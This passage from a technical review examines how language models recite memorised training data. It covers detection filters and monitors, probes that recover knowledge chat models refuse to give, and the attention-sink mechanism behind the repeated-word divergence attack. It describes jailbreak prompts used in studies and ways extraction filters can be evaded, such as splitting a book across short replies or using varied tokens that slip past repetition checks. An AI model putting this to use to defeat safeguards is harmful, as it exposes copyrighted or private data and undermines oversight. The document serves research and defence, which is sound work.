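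None of these checks can count text that a model has memorised but not yet produced. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release $N$ fish, later catch $K$ fish, and count the $L$ that are marked. They then estimate the population as $NK/L$. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, whereas a model recites some strings far more often than others.

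Suppose a model has memorised 1,010 strings. Ten of them account for half of its recitations and the other thousand for the rest, with the strings in each group equally likely. Two batches of 100 recitations would each contain about 59 different strings, with about 12 appearing in both. The fish formula gives $59 \times 59 / 12$, or about 290, which is far below 1,010. The Good–Turing estimator does not assume that all strings are equally likely. About 48 of the 100 recitations in the first batch would be strings that appeared only once, so it estimates a 48 per cent chance that the next recitation is new, which is correct for this model.

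Nasr and colleagues used that chance to estimate a total by simulating further recitations. At each step they drew at random whether the next recitation was new, using the estimated chance, then updated the counts and estimated the chance again. For GPT-Neo 6B, they estimated a total of about 3.6 million distinct 50-token sequences from a billion tokens of output, but extracted over 30 million from 500 times as much output. Good–Turing, which requires only a tally of confirmed matches, still came closer than the other estimators they tried.

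### Near-verbatim copies

Exact matching fails if the recited text differs even slightly from the original. Suppose a model recites the railway club's newsletter as "The Thornby club meets on alternate Tuesdays above the chandler's on Quay Street, and Mrs Oduya keeps the spare key," where the original has "in Quay Street". Only one word in twenty has changed, but the longest common span, the longest run of words in both versions, is just ten words. The edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into the other, is one.

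For whole books, Ahmed and colleagues needed a measure that tolerates such slips without counting coincidental matches. Their program finds the longest common span of the book and the output, then searches the text on either side of it in the same way until it has an ordered list of matching blocks. It joins blocks at most two words apart and drops any still shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks up to ten words apart and drops any shorter than 100. Near-verbatim recall is the share of the book's words in the remaining blocks, and it is the score in the earlier table for the Harry Potter novel.

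In a passage that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recited from *Frankenstein*, the program joined six fragments into one block of 141 words. In one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs for *The Da Vinci Code*, all the fragments were too short, so the program counted none of the passage. The method requires only the output and a copy of the book. Ahmed and colleagues accepted false negatives to avoid false positives, so the program can miss passages that are out of order or too broken up to reach 100 words.

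With an open model, researchers can measure the risk of a near-copy without waiting for the model to produce one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, wanted to find the total probability of all continuations within five token edits of the true continuation. There are too many to add up one by one, since over a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Generating continuations at random and counting the near-copies can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

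Their method builds 20 continuations in parallel. At each step, it extends each one with its 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most likely. After 50 steps, it adds up the probabilities of those among the final 800 candidates that are within five edits of the real text. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 continuations.

The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near-copies, though it is unlikely to have dropped many probable ones. For a 50-token passage to have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87, so it can depart from the model's most probable token at no more than nine steps. In the *Great Gatsby* passage that Llama 1 13B ended with an ellipsis, the exact text had a probability of 14 per cent, and the exact text and near-copies together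 had at least 72 per cent.

Cooper and colleagues applied four standards to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The shares that counted as extractable were:

| What the test considers | Exact copies only | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| All continuations found, if their total probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

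The standard test (top left) found less than a quarter as many cases as the most inclusive one. The extra cases are unlikely to be false positives, because rates stayed near zero under every test on 5,000 newer passages. Some near-copies differ from the original only in typography. Llama 2 70B had a 78 per cent chance of producing a near-copy of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, where a typical change was an extra space after a dash. A test for exact copies could have missed this passage completely. The method can't be used on most commercial services because it needs the token probabilities as well as the passage to look for.

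### Filters on a running service

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made suffix-array search fast enough to use while someone is waiting. The system compares a reply from an OLMo model with the model's entire training data, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B. For each position in the reply, it looks up the rest of the reply in the suffix array's alphabetical list. The full remainder is rarely in the data, but the longest match starting at that position is in one of the two entries beside where the remainder would be listed. The system therefore needs only one lookup per position, and it runs all the lookups in parallel. On 98 conversations with replies averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds.

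OLMoTrace shows its matches to users, but an output filter could use the same kind of search to block them. Its operator would need the texts to match against, but not access to the model's internals. Such a filter would give false positives whenever a user pastes in a well-known text and asks the model to correct the spelling. It would also flag stock phrases unless the minimum match length were high. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the reply. Their system traced the words "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, but the model could have learned the phrase elsewhere.

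Small changes cause false negatives, as with near-verbatim copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on stretches of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, it fell behind by 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many other programs.

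Ahmed and colleagues found that the commercial services' filters were less of an obstacle when each reply was short. A filter that examines replies one at a time may therefore miss a book reproduced across many short replies.

Repetition checks are simpler still, because they need no list of protected texts. A program can count repeated tokens in the reply or, as OpenAI's filter did after the 2023 attack, in the prompt. The first version of that filter missed repeated strings of several tokens. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) kept meaningless repetition out of their counts of recited text by discarding any matching passage whose ratio of different tokens to total tokens was below 0.1. Used as a live check, the same ratio would flag a reply stuck on one word, but also harmless replies such as a long row of zeros in a spreadsheet. It would miss a novel recited on request,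 since novels are not repetitive.

### Entropy before recited text

A filter can recognise recited text only after some of it has appeared, so Ko and colleagues looked for an earlier sign. They gave Llama 2 70B, an open base model, 500 prompts that asked it to repeat a token. The model diverged from the repetition in 78 per cent of cases. Most of the divergent text was meaningless, so divergence alone is a poor predictor of recitation.

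The signal they propose is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If token $u$ in the vocabulary $V$ has probability $p_{t,u}$ at step $t$, the entropy in bits is

$$H_t = -\sum_{u \in V} p_{t,u} \log_2 p_{t,u}.$$

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 97 per cent and three others 1 per cent each. The entropy is

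$$-0.97 \log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

If it gives 100 tokens a probability of 1 per cent each, the entropy is

$$-100 \times 0.01 \log_2 0.01 = \log_2 100 \approx 6.64 \text{ bits}.$$

While a model is repeating a word as instructed, its entropy should be close to the first figure. Ko and colleagues report that entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens just before the model began to recite memorised text, which in their example was Psalm 23. When the model produced nonsense or kept repeating the word, any rise was usually smaller and shorter.

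There is less evidence than 500 prompts would suggest. When Ko and colleagues compared attacks, repetition prompts led Llama 2 70B to recite a passage of 50 tokens in only one of 500 runs (0.2 per cent). Their average entropies come from two other kinds of attack. In one, entropy averaged 6.64 bits over the five tokens before recited text, compared with 6.10 bits in runs without recited text. In the other, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits respectively.

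The entropy gap in the first attack is too small to detect recitation reliably. The comparison is also uneven, because in the runs without recited text the researchers measured the first five tokens of the output, where a model may be more or less certain for other reasons. They do not report what share of recitations a given entropy threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

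Ko and colleagues argue that the entropy spike is necessary for this kind of recitation but not sufficient. Many harmless outputs would probably set off an entropy alarm too, since a story can open in thousands of ways and a character can have almost any name. The alarm is also likely to miss recitation on request, because there is no obvious reason for entropy to rise before a model continues a novel from its first sentence. Entropy should fall steeply once the model is reciting, because each memorised token has a high probability, so a spike followed by a long stretch of low entropy might be a more specific sign than the spike alone. Either alarm would need the token probabilities at every step, which the company running the model has.

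### Monitors that read a model's internal state

Some monitors use the numbers a model computes while making a prediction. *RePCS* (2025) describes several, most of them for systems that give a model documents to answer from. LLM-Check (2024) measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens and the size of its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. ReDeEP (2025) examines attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It reports that some heads consistently carry memorised content while others depend on the supplied documents. Only a model's operator, or someone with an open copy of the model, can run these monitors.

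Other detectors examine only the model's output. *RePCS* introduces a method that runs the model with and without the documents and calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is unrelated to the divergence in the repeated-word attack. A small value suggests that the documents made little difference and that the answer came from memory. The check adds less than 5 per cent to the response time. It could give a false positive when the documents confirm what the model would have answered anyway.

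These tools would need fresh testing before anyone relied on them to catch recited training data, because "memorised" here also covers facts stated in entirely new words. SelfCheckGPT, one of the older detectors, generates an answer several times and treats disagreement as a warning. It would therefore tend to pass a well-memorised passage, which usually comes out the same each time. None of the detectors was designed to notice when a chat model stops behaving like an assistant. A developer who has kept the base model could check for this by comparing the two models' predictions token by token and watching for them to converge.

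## The view that fine-tuning governs expression and leaves knowledge intact

If fine-tuning changes only how a model expresses itself, a base model and the chat model built from it should make nearly the same predictions at most points in a reply. This view would also explain why an odd prompt can make the chat model produce text that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

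Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this view its name and usual wording in *LIMA*. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The web contains quarrels, exam papers and helpful answers, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, fine-tuning makes the model default to helpful answers.

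People use the hypothesis to support two claims. The stronger one is that fine-tuning changes only the model's final choice of words. The weaker one is that knowledge from pretraining persists, whatever else fine-tuning changes.

If fine-tuning mainly selects a style, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers rated its replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. They also tended to prefer it to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data cut its failures in longer dialogues from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

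The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples contained a refusal of a harmful or toxic request. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit, and recommended a drug to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. A few examples can apparently teach a model to refuse blatant requests, but recognising disguised ones seems to require more than a change of style.

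Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing base and chat models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent.

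The tokens the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, it made the same predictions as the fine-tuned model for "Chihuahua" and for the dog's weight and length. The two models' predictions also grew closer as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues then made base models act as assistants without fine-tuning by putting general instructions and three example exchanges before each request. With strong base models, this method matched or beat some fine-tuned versions in their evaluation.

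The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because any two competent language models will agree on many tokens, such as "Angeles" after "Los". The count also gives every token equal weight, and the tokens on which the models differed included "sorry" and "cannot". Suppose a chat model begins a 50-token refusal with "Sorry" where the base model would have begun a set of instructions, and the two agree on the other 49 tokens. Their agreement is 98 per cent, yet the user gets a refusal instead of instructions. If refusing counts as style, then style includes most of what safety fine-tuning is for. The comparison does fit later evidence that safety behaviour depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.

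### Decoding refused answers from hidden states

If a chat model still has the knowledge it refuses to share, researchers might be able to find it inside the model. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tests this on three open chat models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B.

They used linear probes. A model computes a hidden state for each token at every layer, and a linear probe multiplies each of the state's few thousand numbers by a weight and adds up the results to predict some quantity $y$. Given hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and known values $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the researcher finds the weights

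$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

and then tests them on examples that played no part in the fitting. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents in the data. Probes are simple by design. A more complicated formula might work out the answer for itself, whereas a linear probe is more likely to succeed only if the information is already in the hidden state in a fairly direct form.

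Shrivastava and Holtzman chose questions with numerical answers that chat models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share of them who regularly lie at work. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 fictional people. On average, the models refused 63 per cent of the time. To get answers anyway, the researchers used two kinds of jailbreak. One showed the model five similar questions with answers, and the other had it play an amoral character.

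Separately, they gave each model a harmless sentence saying only that a document described a certain country, occupation or person. The probe had to predict the jailbroken answer from the hidden state at the end of that sentence. Since the sentence did not mention IQ or lying, any relevant information had to come from what the model associated with the name.

For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's answers about occupations was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, but often reached about 0.6. For the average IQ of a country, the correlation was above 0.8 across models. Correlations were weaker for political leaders and fictional people. The researchers reported results from the best layer for each question, which inflates the correlations somewhat. They also compared the predictions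 with the model's own answers, not with the truth, so a probe may have recovered a prejudice rather than a fact.

The more important experiment used base models, which answer such questions without a jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes to the base models' hidden states and answers, then applied them unchanged to the chat models. On many questions, these probes predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as probes fitted to the chat models. This is good evidence that the information persisted. A probe assigns a weight to each position in the hidden state, so it would fail if fine-tuning had deleted the information or moved it.

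The transfer worked best for countries and often failed for political leaders and fictional people. The failures are hard to interpret because probes fitted directly to the chat models also did badly on many of the same questions, so the models may have had no stable answer to preserve. The jailbreak may also have led the models to make up some answers. Predictions usually improved when the researchers fitted probes to hidden states from the jailbreak prompts instead of the harmless sentence. For the jailbreak with five examples, they improved by more than 0.1 in nearly every case.

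### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose the hidden state for a country reflects its wealth, and the model gives higher IQ figures for richer countries. A probe could predict those figures by detecting wealth, even if the model stored nothing about countries' IQs. The hidden state could also contain information that no later layer uses.

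Shrivastava and Holtzman therefore tested whether the probes' predictions matched the models' choices in a different task. For each question, they sampled 15,000 pairs and asked the model to compare them, for instance by naming the country with more income inequality. They converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. It gives each item $i$ a score $s_i$ such that

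$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

If the model uses the information the probe picks up to make its choices, the scores and the probe's predictions should rank the items similarly. For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation was above 0.7 for both the IQ of occupations and the percentage of women in them.

This result makes it more plausible that the model uses the information, but it is another correlation. In the earlier example, wealth could explain the choices as well as the figures. The researchers also had to jailbreak the models to get the comparisons, so the test does not show that refused information affects ordinary replies. One of the two examples barely counts as refused knowledge, since Gemma 2 9B declined the question about women only 10 per cent of the time. A stronger test would be to change the hidden state in the direction the probe identifies and check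 whether the choices change.

The study also covered only numerical answers, in models with at most 9 billion parameters. A rough figure associated with an occupation is much simpler than instructions for something dangerous, and the instructions might not survive fine-tuning in the same way.

### How much information it takes to adapt a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that people disagree about the superficial alignment hypothesis partly because nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Their 2026 restatement avoids both words. It measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. If the program can use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of reaching score $\delta$ on task $T$ is

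$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one from scratch. Similarly, a French speaker needs only a one-sentence request to translate a letter, while someone who knows no French would first need a dictionary and a grammar book.

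A program here can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Its length includes all of these but not standard software libraries. The researchers tried many programs of each kind on SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, and kept the shortest they found for each score.

Some of the programs were tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the unadapted models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following detailed instructions took larger programs, and the best scores required slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

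The last few points of performance could require a very large program. Pretrained SmolLM3 kept improving on the maths problems until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, which is about the size of a complete new set of weights for this 3-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3 7B reached its best score with a program of only about 600 kilobytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared different stages of training. No program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1 per cent on the maths problems when its weights were random, but the best program reached 67.6 per cent after pretraining. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte barely improved the scores of either Olmo 3 7B or SmolLM3. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent after post-training. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

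The results before post-training are the better evidence for the hypothesis. The program lengths are upper limits, and finding a shorter program would strengthen the case. The fall in program length after post-training is more ambiguous. Both models' post-training data included training material for these two tests, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the fall. If so, post-training may have added information to the weights that the program previously had to supply.

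The measure also applies to safety, where a jailbreak counts as a very short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much easier an unsafe task becomes for someone who has a model's weights. They did not test refusals, but if fine-tuning adds only a few hundred bytes to the prompt needed for a harmful answer, the answer is still easy to get.

### What more fine-tuning adds

The hypothesis predicts that a small set of examples will bring out most of what a model can do. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance kept improving well beyond that. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, multi-step questions or instruction following. The score $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

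$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, for example, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. In an analysis of the wrong answers, format mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but the number of reasoning mistakes kept falling as the researchers added more.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 examples from *LIMA* and, separately, on 1,000 maths examples. The *LIMA* version solved 14.7 per cent of the maths problems and the maths version solved 46.5 per cent, but GPT-4o preferred the *LIMA* version's replies to those problems 84.4 per cent of the time. A pleasant style can evidently hide a large difference in ability, which weakens the evidence from the preference ratings that Zhou and colleagues relied on.

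Fine-tuning can also teach new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that postdate Llama 3 8B's pretraining data and fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. A version already trained on multi-step questions improved from 27 to 55 per cent. The model still made up details about many of the events.

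These findings count against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style, but they are not evidence that it removes knowledge. The rising maths scores do not prove that the models learned new maths, since the models may have become better at using what they already knew. Base models that started with higher scores also stayed ahead as the number of examples grew.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their version of the hypothesis never required performance to level off early. It concerns how much information the model needs to reach a target score. A program the size of one ordinary image file got Olmo 3 32B to 78.4 per cent on the maths problems, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because what counts as a short program or a high score is a matter of judgement and the researchers decline to set a threshold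 for either.

### What a model represents and what it answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) tested more directly whether post-training changes a model's internal representations or only how it turns them into answers. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

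Laubrock compared the models' answers with linear probes by means of a measure of sensitivity, $d'$. For the truth judgements, it depends on the chance that a model leans more towards "true" for a random true statement than for a random false one. If this chance is $A$, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(A).$$

Guessing gives 0. A value of 0.80 means that the model leans the right way for about 71 per cent of pairs, and −0.88 means about 27 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The maximum in this test was 4.54. Four of the models had the following results on negated statements:

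| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Probe, final model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 4.54 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 3.80 |

Probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus still answered badly, but post-training largely or completely fixed this. Probes also separated human from AI texts well, but the models' judgements of authorship were often close to guessing or worse, and post-training lowered their sensitivity by another 0.34 on average. Fine-tuning can therefore improve or damage a model's use of information it already has.

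To test for causation, Laubrock copied hidden states from one version of a model into another, a technique called activation patching. If a base model starts to answer like its fine-tuned version after receiving some of that version's hidden states, those states carry the effect of fine-tuning. From about the middle layers onward, patching the hidden states at the text itself made little or no difference in most cases. Patching those at the words after the text, such as the question and the cue to answer, transferred most or all of the effect. This fits the view that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model uses what it represents.

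In the lower layers, however, fine-tuning had sometimes changed the representation too. When the base version of OLMo 2 received the fine-tuned version's states for a negated statement at layer 12 of 32, it gained 82 per cent of the improvement. In three other models, the largest effect was between 19 and 45 per cent. The OLMo 2 result held when the question came after the statement, so it was not simply an effect of the question on how the model processed the statement. This is strong evidence against the claim that fine-tuning changes nothing inside the model.

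In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and found large changes only in the last layers. In OLMo 2 32B, a similarity score that is 1 for identical arrangements stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. This seems at first to conflict with the findings of Laubrock, who combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another and traced the changes in judgement to early and middle layers.

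The two results are probably compatible, because a small change in an early layer affects every layer after it. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned only a block of middle layers. The model solved 37.5 per cent of a set of maths problems, compared with 28 per cent when they spread the training across all layers. Results from the combined models also call for some caution, because a few of Laubrock's did better or worse than both versions they came from.

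In a final experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correct judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. Sensitivity on new articles was −0.30 without these examples and 4.28 with them. On short chat messages, however, the same examples made the answers worse than guessing, at −0.58, although a probe could still separate the human messages from the AI ones.

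The reason seems to be that different features distinguish AI writing from human writing in news and in chat. A probe fitted to news articles in the base model also reversed the human and AI labels on the chat messages, and its scores closely tracked the fine-tuned model's answers. The examples apparently taught the model to base its answers on a signal that was there before fine-tuning.

### Knowledge persists, but the model does change

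The evidence supports the weak claim, that knowledge from pretraining largely persists. Probes trained on base models still work on chat models, and researchers have recovered long passages of memorised books by fine-tuning chat models further. The strong claim is false for at least some judgements, because fine-tuning changed how models represented a statement before they answered. In four of Laubrock's six models, probes also found less information where the answer forms after post-training, for at least one set of texts. It is reasonable to extend the weak claim to dangerous capabilities, but none of these studies tested whether such capabilities survive safety fine-tuning.

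Jailbreaks and extraction attacks depend only on the weak claim that the knowledge is still in the model. They can succeed even if fine-tuning has changed much else. But the weak claim does not explain why one prompt brings the knowledge out and another fails, such as why asking gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat some words brought out far more training data than asking it to repeat others.

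## The view that divergence is a fault in the attention mechanism

A model that has written "poem" several hundred times may no longer use its context correctly. On this view, the repeated-word attack exploits a defect in how language models process text, one that would exist even if nobody had trained the model to chat or refuse requests.

### Clues from the original attack

Nasr and colleagues could not explain their attack in 2023, but some of their measurements suggested a fault in the attention mechanism. The service for gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide token probabilities, so they measured the related model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which follows instructions but is not tuned for conversation. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the chance of another repeat fell rapidly from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. For words of two or three tokens, the chance stayed above 99 per cent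 after several thousand repeats.

Fine-tuning might teach a model to stop a pointless task, but it doesn't easily explain why stopping should depend on how the tokeniser splits a word.

The single-token rule has exceptions, such as the two-token strings that Breitenbach and Wood used. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) covers the same experiments as the 2023 paper but more cautiously describes repetition of two or three tokens as "more variable in its success".

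Developers pack several documents into one pretraining example and put a special token between them. Neighbouring documents are usually unrelated, so the model learns to ignore everything before that token. Anyone who could insert the token into a prompt might make the model drop its instructions and start a new document, but OpenAI prevents users from inserting it. Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating one token many times had a similar effect.

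They tested this on LLaMA 7B, where the equivalent is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that opens every text. As the repetitions increased, the last layer's representation of the repeated token quickly came to resemble that of the BOS token, which did not happen with ordinary generated text. A model in this state may predict much as it would at the start of a document. But LLaMA 7B diverged without reproducing any training data, so the resemblance cannot fully explain what ChatGPT did.

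### Attention sinks

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads. For every token $i$, a head computes three lists of numbers from the token's hidden state: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

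Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The sums stop at $i$ because a token cannot attend to later tokens, a restriction called the causal mask.

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models put most of the surplus on the first token, called an attention sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, found that the first token received more than 30 per cent of the attention on average in 99 per cent of the heads of Llama 3.2 3B.

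A sink is useful because it works as an off switch for a head, which adds almost nothing to the model's calculation when it attends almost entirely to a token with little content. Models come to depend on sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when software saves memory by dropping the oldest tokens of a long text, perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are gone, and that keeping just four of them prevents the jump.

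### How a repeated token passes for a first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama 2 7B creates its attention sink. In the first attention layer, the heads make most tokens attend to other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its output is its own value alone. This difference is clear enough for a single neuron in the same layer to separate first tokens from all others.

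In the second layer, two neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the first token's hidden state. From then on, heads throughout the model attend to that token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports the same sequence in Llama 2 7B, where the size of the first token's hidden state and the attention that token receives both jump at about layer 2.

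The size of the first token's hidden state may matter only indirectly, because the model rescales every hidden state to a standard length before the next layer uses it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that the large values in the hidden state outweigh whatever the token originally represented. In Llama 3.1 8B, after two layers, the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is, which gives later attention heads a fixed target.

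The marking step fails on a run of identical tokens. These models encode position only in the queries and keys, so every "poem" in a run has the same value in the first layer. A weighted average of identical values is that same value, whatever the weights. The five-hundredth "poem" therefore gets the same output as a lone "poem" at the start of a text, and it also activates the sink neurons.

Text such as the chat template and the instruction usually comes before the run, and at first it keeps the two outputs different. Suppose that this text is 20 tokens long and a head spreads its attention evenly. The text gets half of the attention after 20 repeats and 2 per cent after 980.

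Yona and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Let $S_n$ be a text with $k$ fixed tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$, and let $S^*$ be the text that consists of $x$ alone. If $T(S)$ is the model's representation of the last token of $S$, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \lVert T(S_n) - T(S^*) \rVert = 0.$$

Informally, the model becomes unable to tell the end of a long enough run from a single token with nothing before it.

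The proof for one layer is short. If the earlier text gets a share $a$ of the attention and no value is longer than $r$, the attention output differs from that of the lone token by at most $2ra$. The weights can be only so unequal, so $a$ is at most $kc/n$ for some constant $c$ that depends on the model. The difference is therefore at most

$$\frac{2rkc}{n},$$

and doubling the length of the run halves this limit. Each later layer can magnify a difference only by a bounded factor, so the difference still shrinks to zero in a model with many layers.

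The theorem gives no useful estimate of how many repeats are needed, and the number could exceed a model's context window. Yona and colleagues therefore tested the first attention layer of Llama 2 with four words. Its outputs clearly converged within 500 repeats.

The same reasoning explains most of the single-token effect. When a word has two tokens, their values alternate, and the average is a mixture that neither token would produce alone. But the marking step can fail without exact repetition. In Llama 2, different heads mark different groups of tokens, and sequences of different tokens from one group also activate the sink neurons. This might explain the Dropbox results if the two tokens in each string belonged to one group, but nobody has checked whether they do in OpenAI's models. Yona and colleagues note that a filter for repeated tokens would miss such sequences. They did not measure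 how often these sequences lead to recited training data.

### Switching off the sink neurons

Yona and colleagues tested whether the sink neurons caused the enlarged hidden states by setting the neurons' output to zero, a procedure called ablation. They prompted Llama 2 with 1,200 repeats of tokens from the song title "Another One Bites the Dust". Ablation shrank the hidden states for both the BOS token and the repeated tokens. It had similar effects in three other models.

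Ablation would be a poor repair because it also removes the normal sink. The researchers' patch leaves the first token unchanged. It takes a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and copies that value to every later position, so only the first token can become a sink.

The table shows how many repeats created false sinks in each model and how the patch affected scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

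| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons | Change in test scores after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 1 | −1.83 to +0.26 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | −0.18 to +0.97 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | −1.11 to −0.48 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | not reported |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, and they are small, although Mistral's scores fell on all five tests. The evidence that the patch stops divergence is weaker, because it consists of example outputs rather than a success rate. The ablation shows that these neurons cause the enlarged hidden states, but it is less certain that the enlarged states cause every case of divergence.

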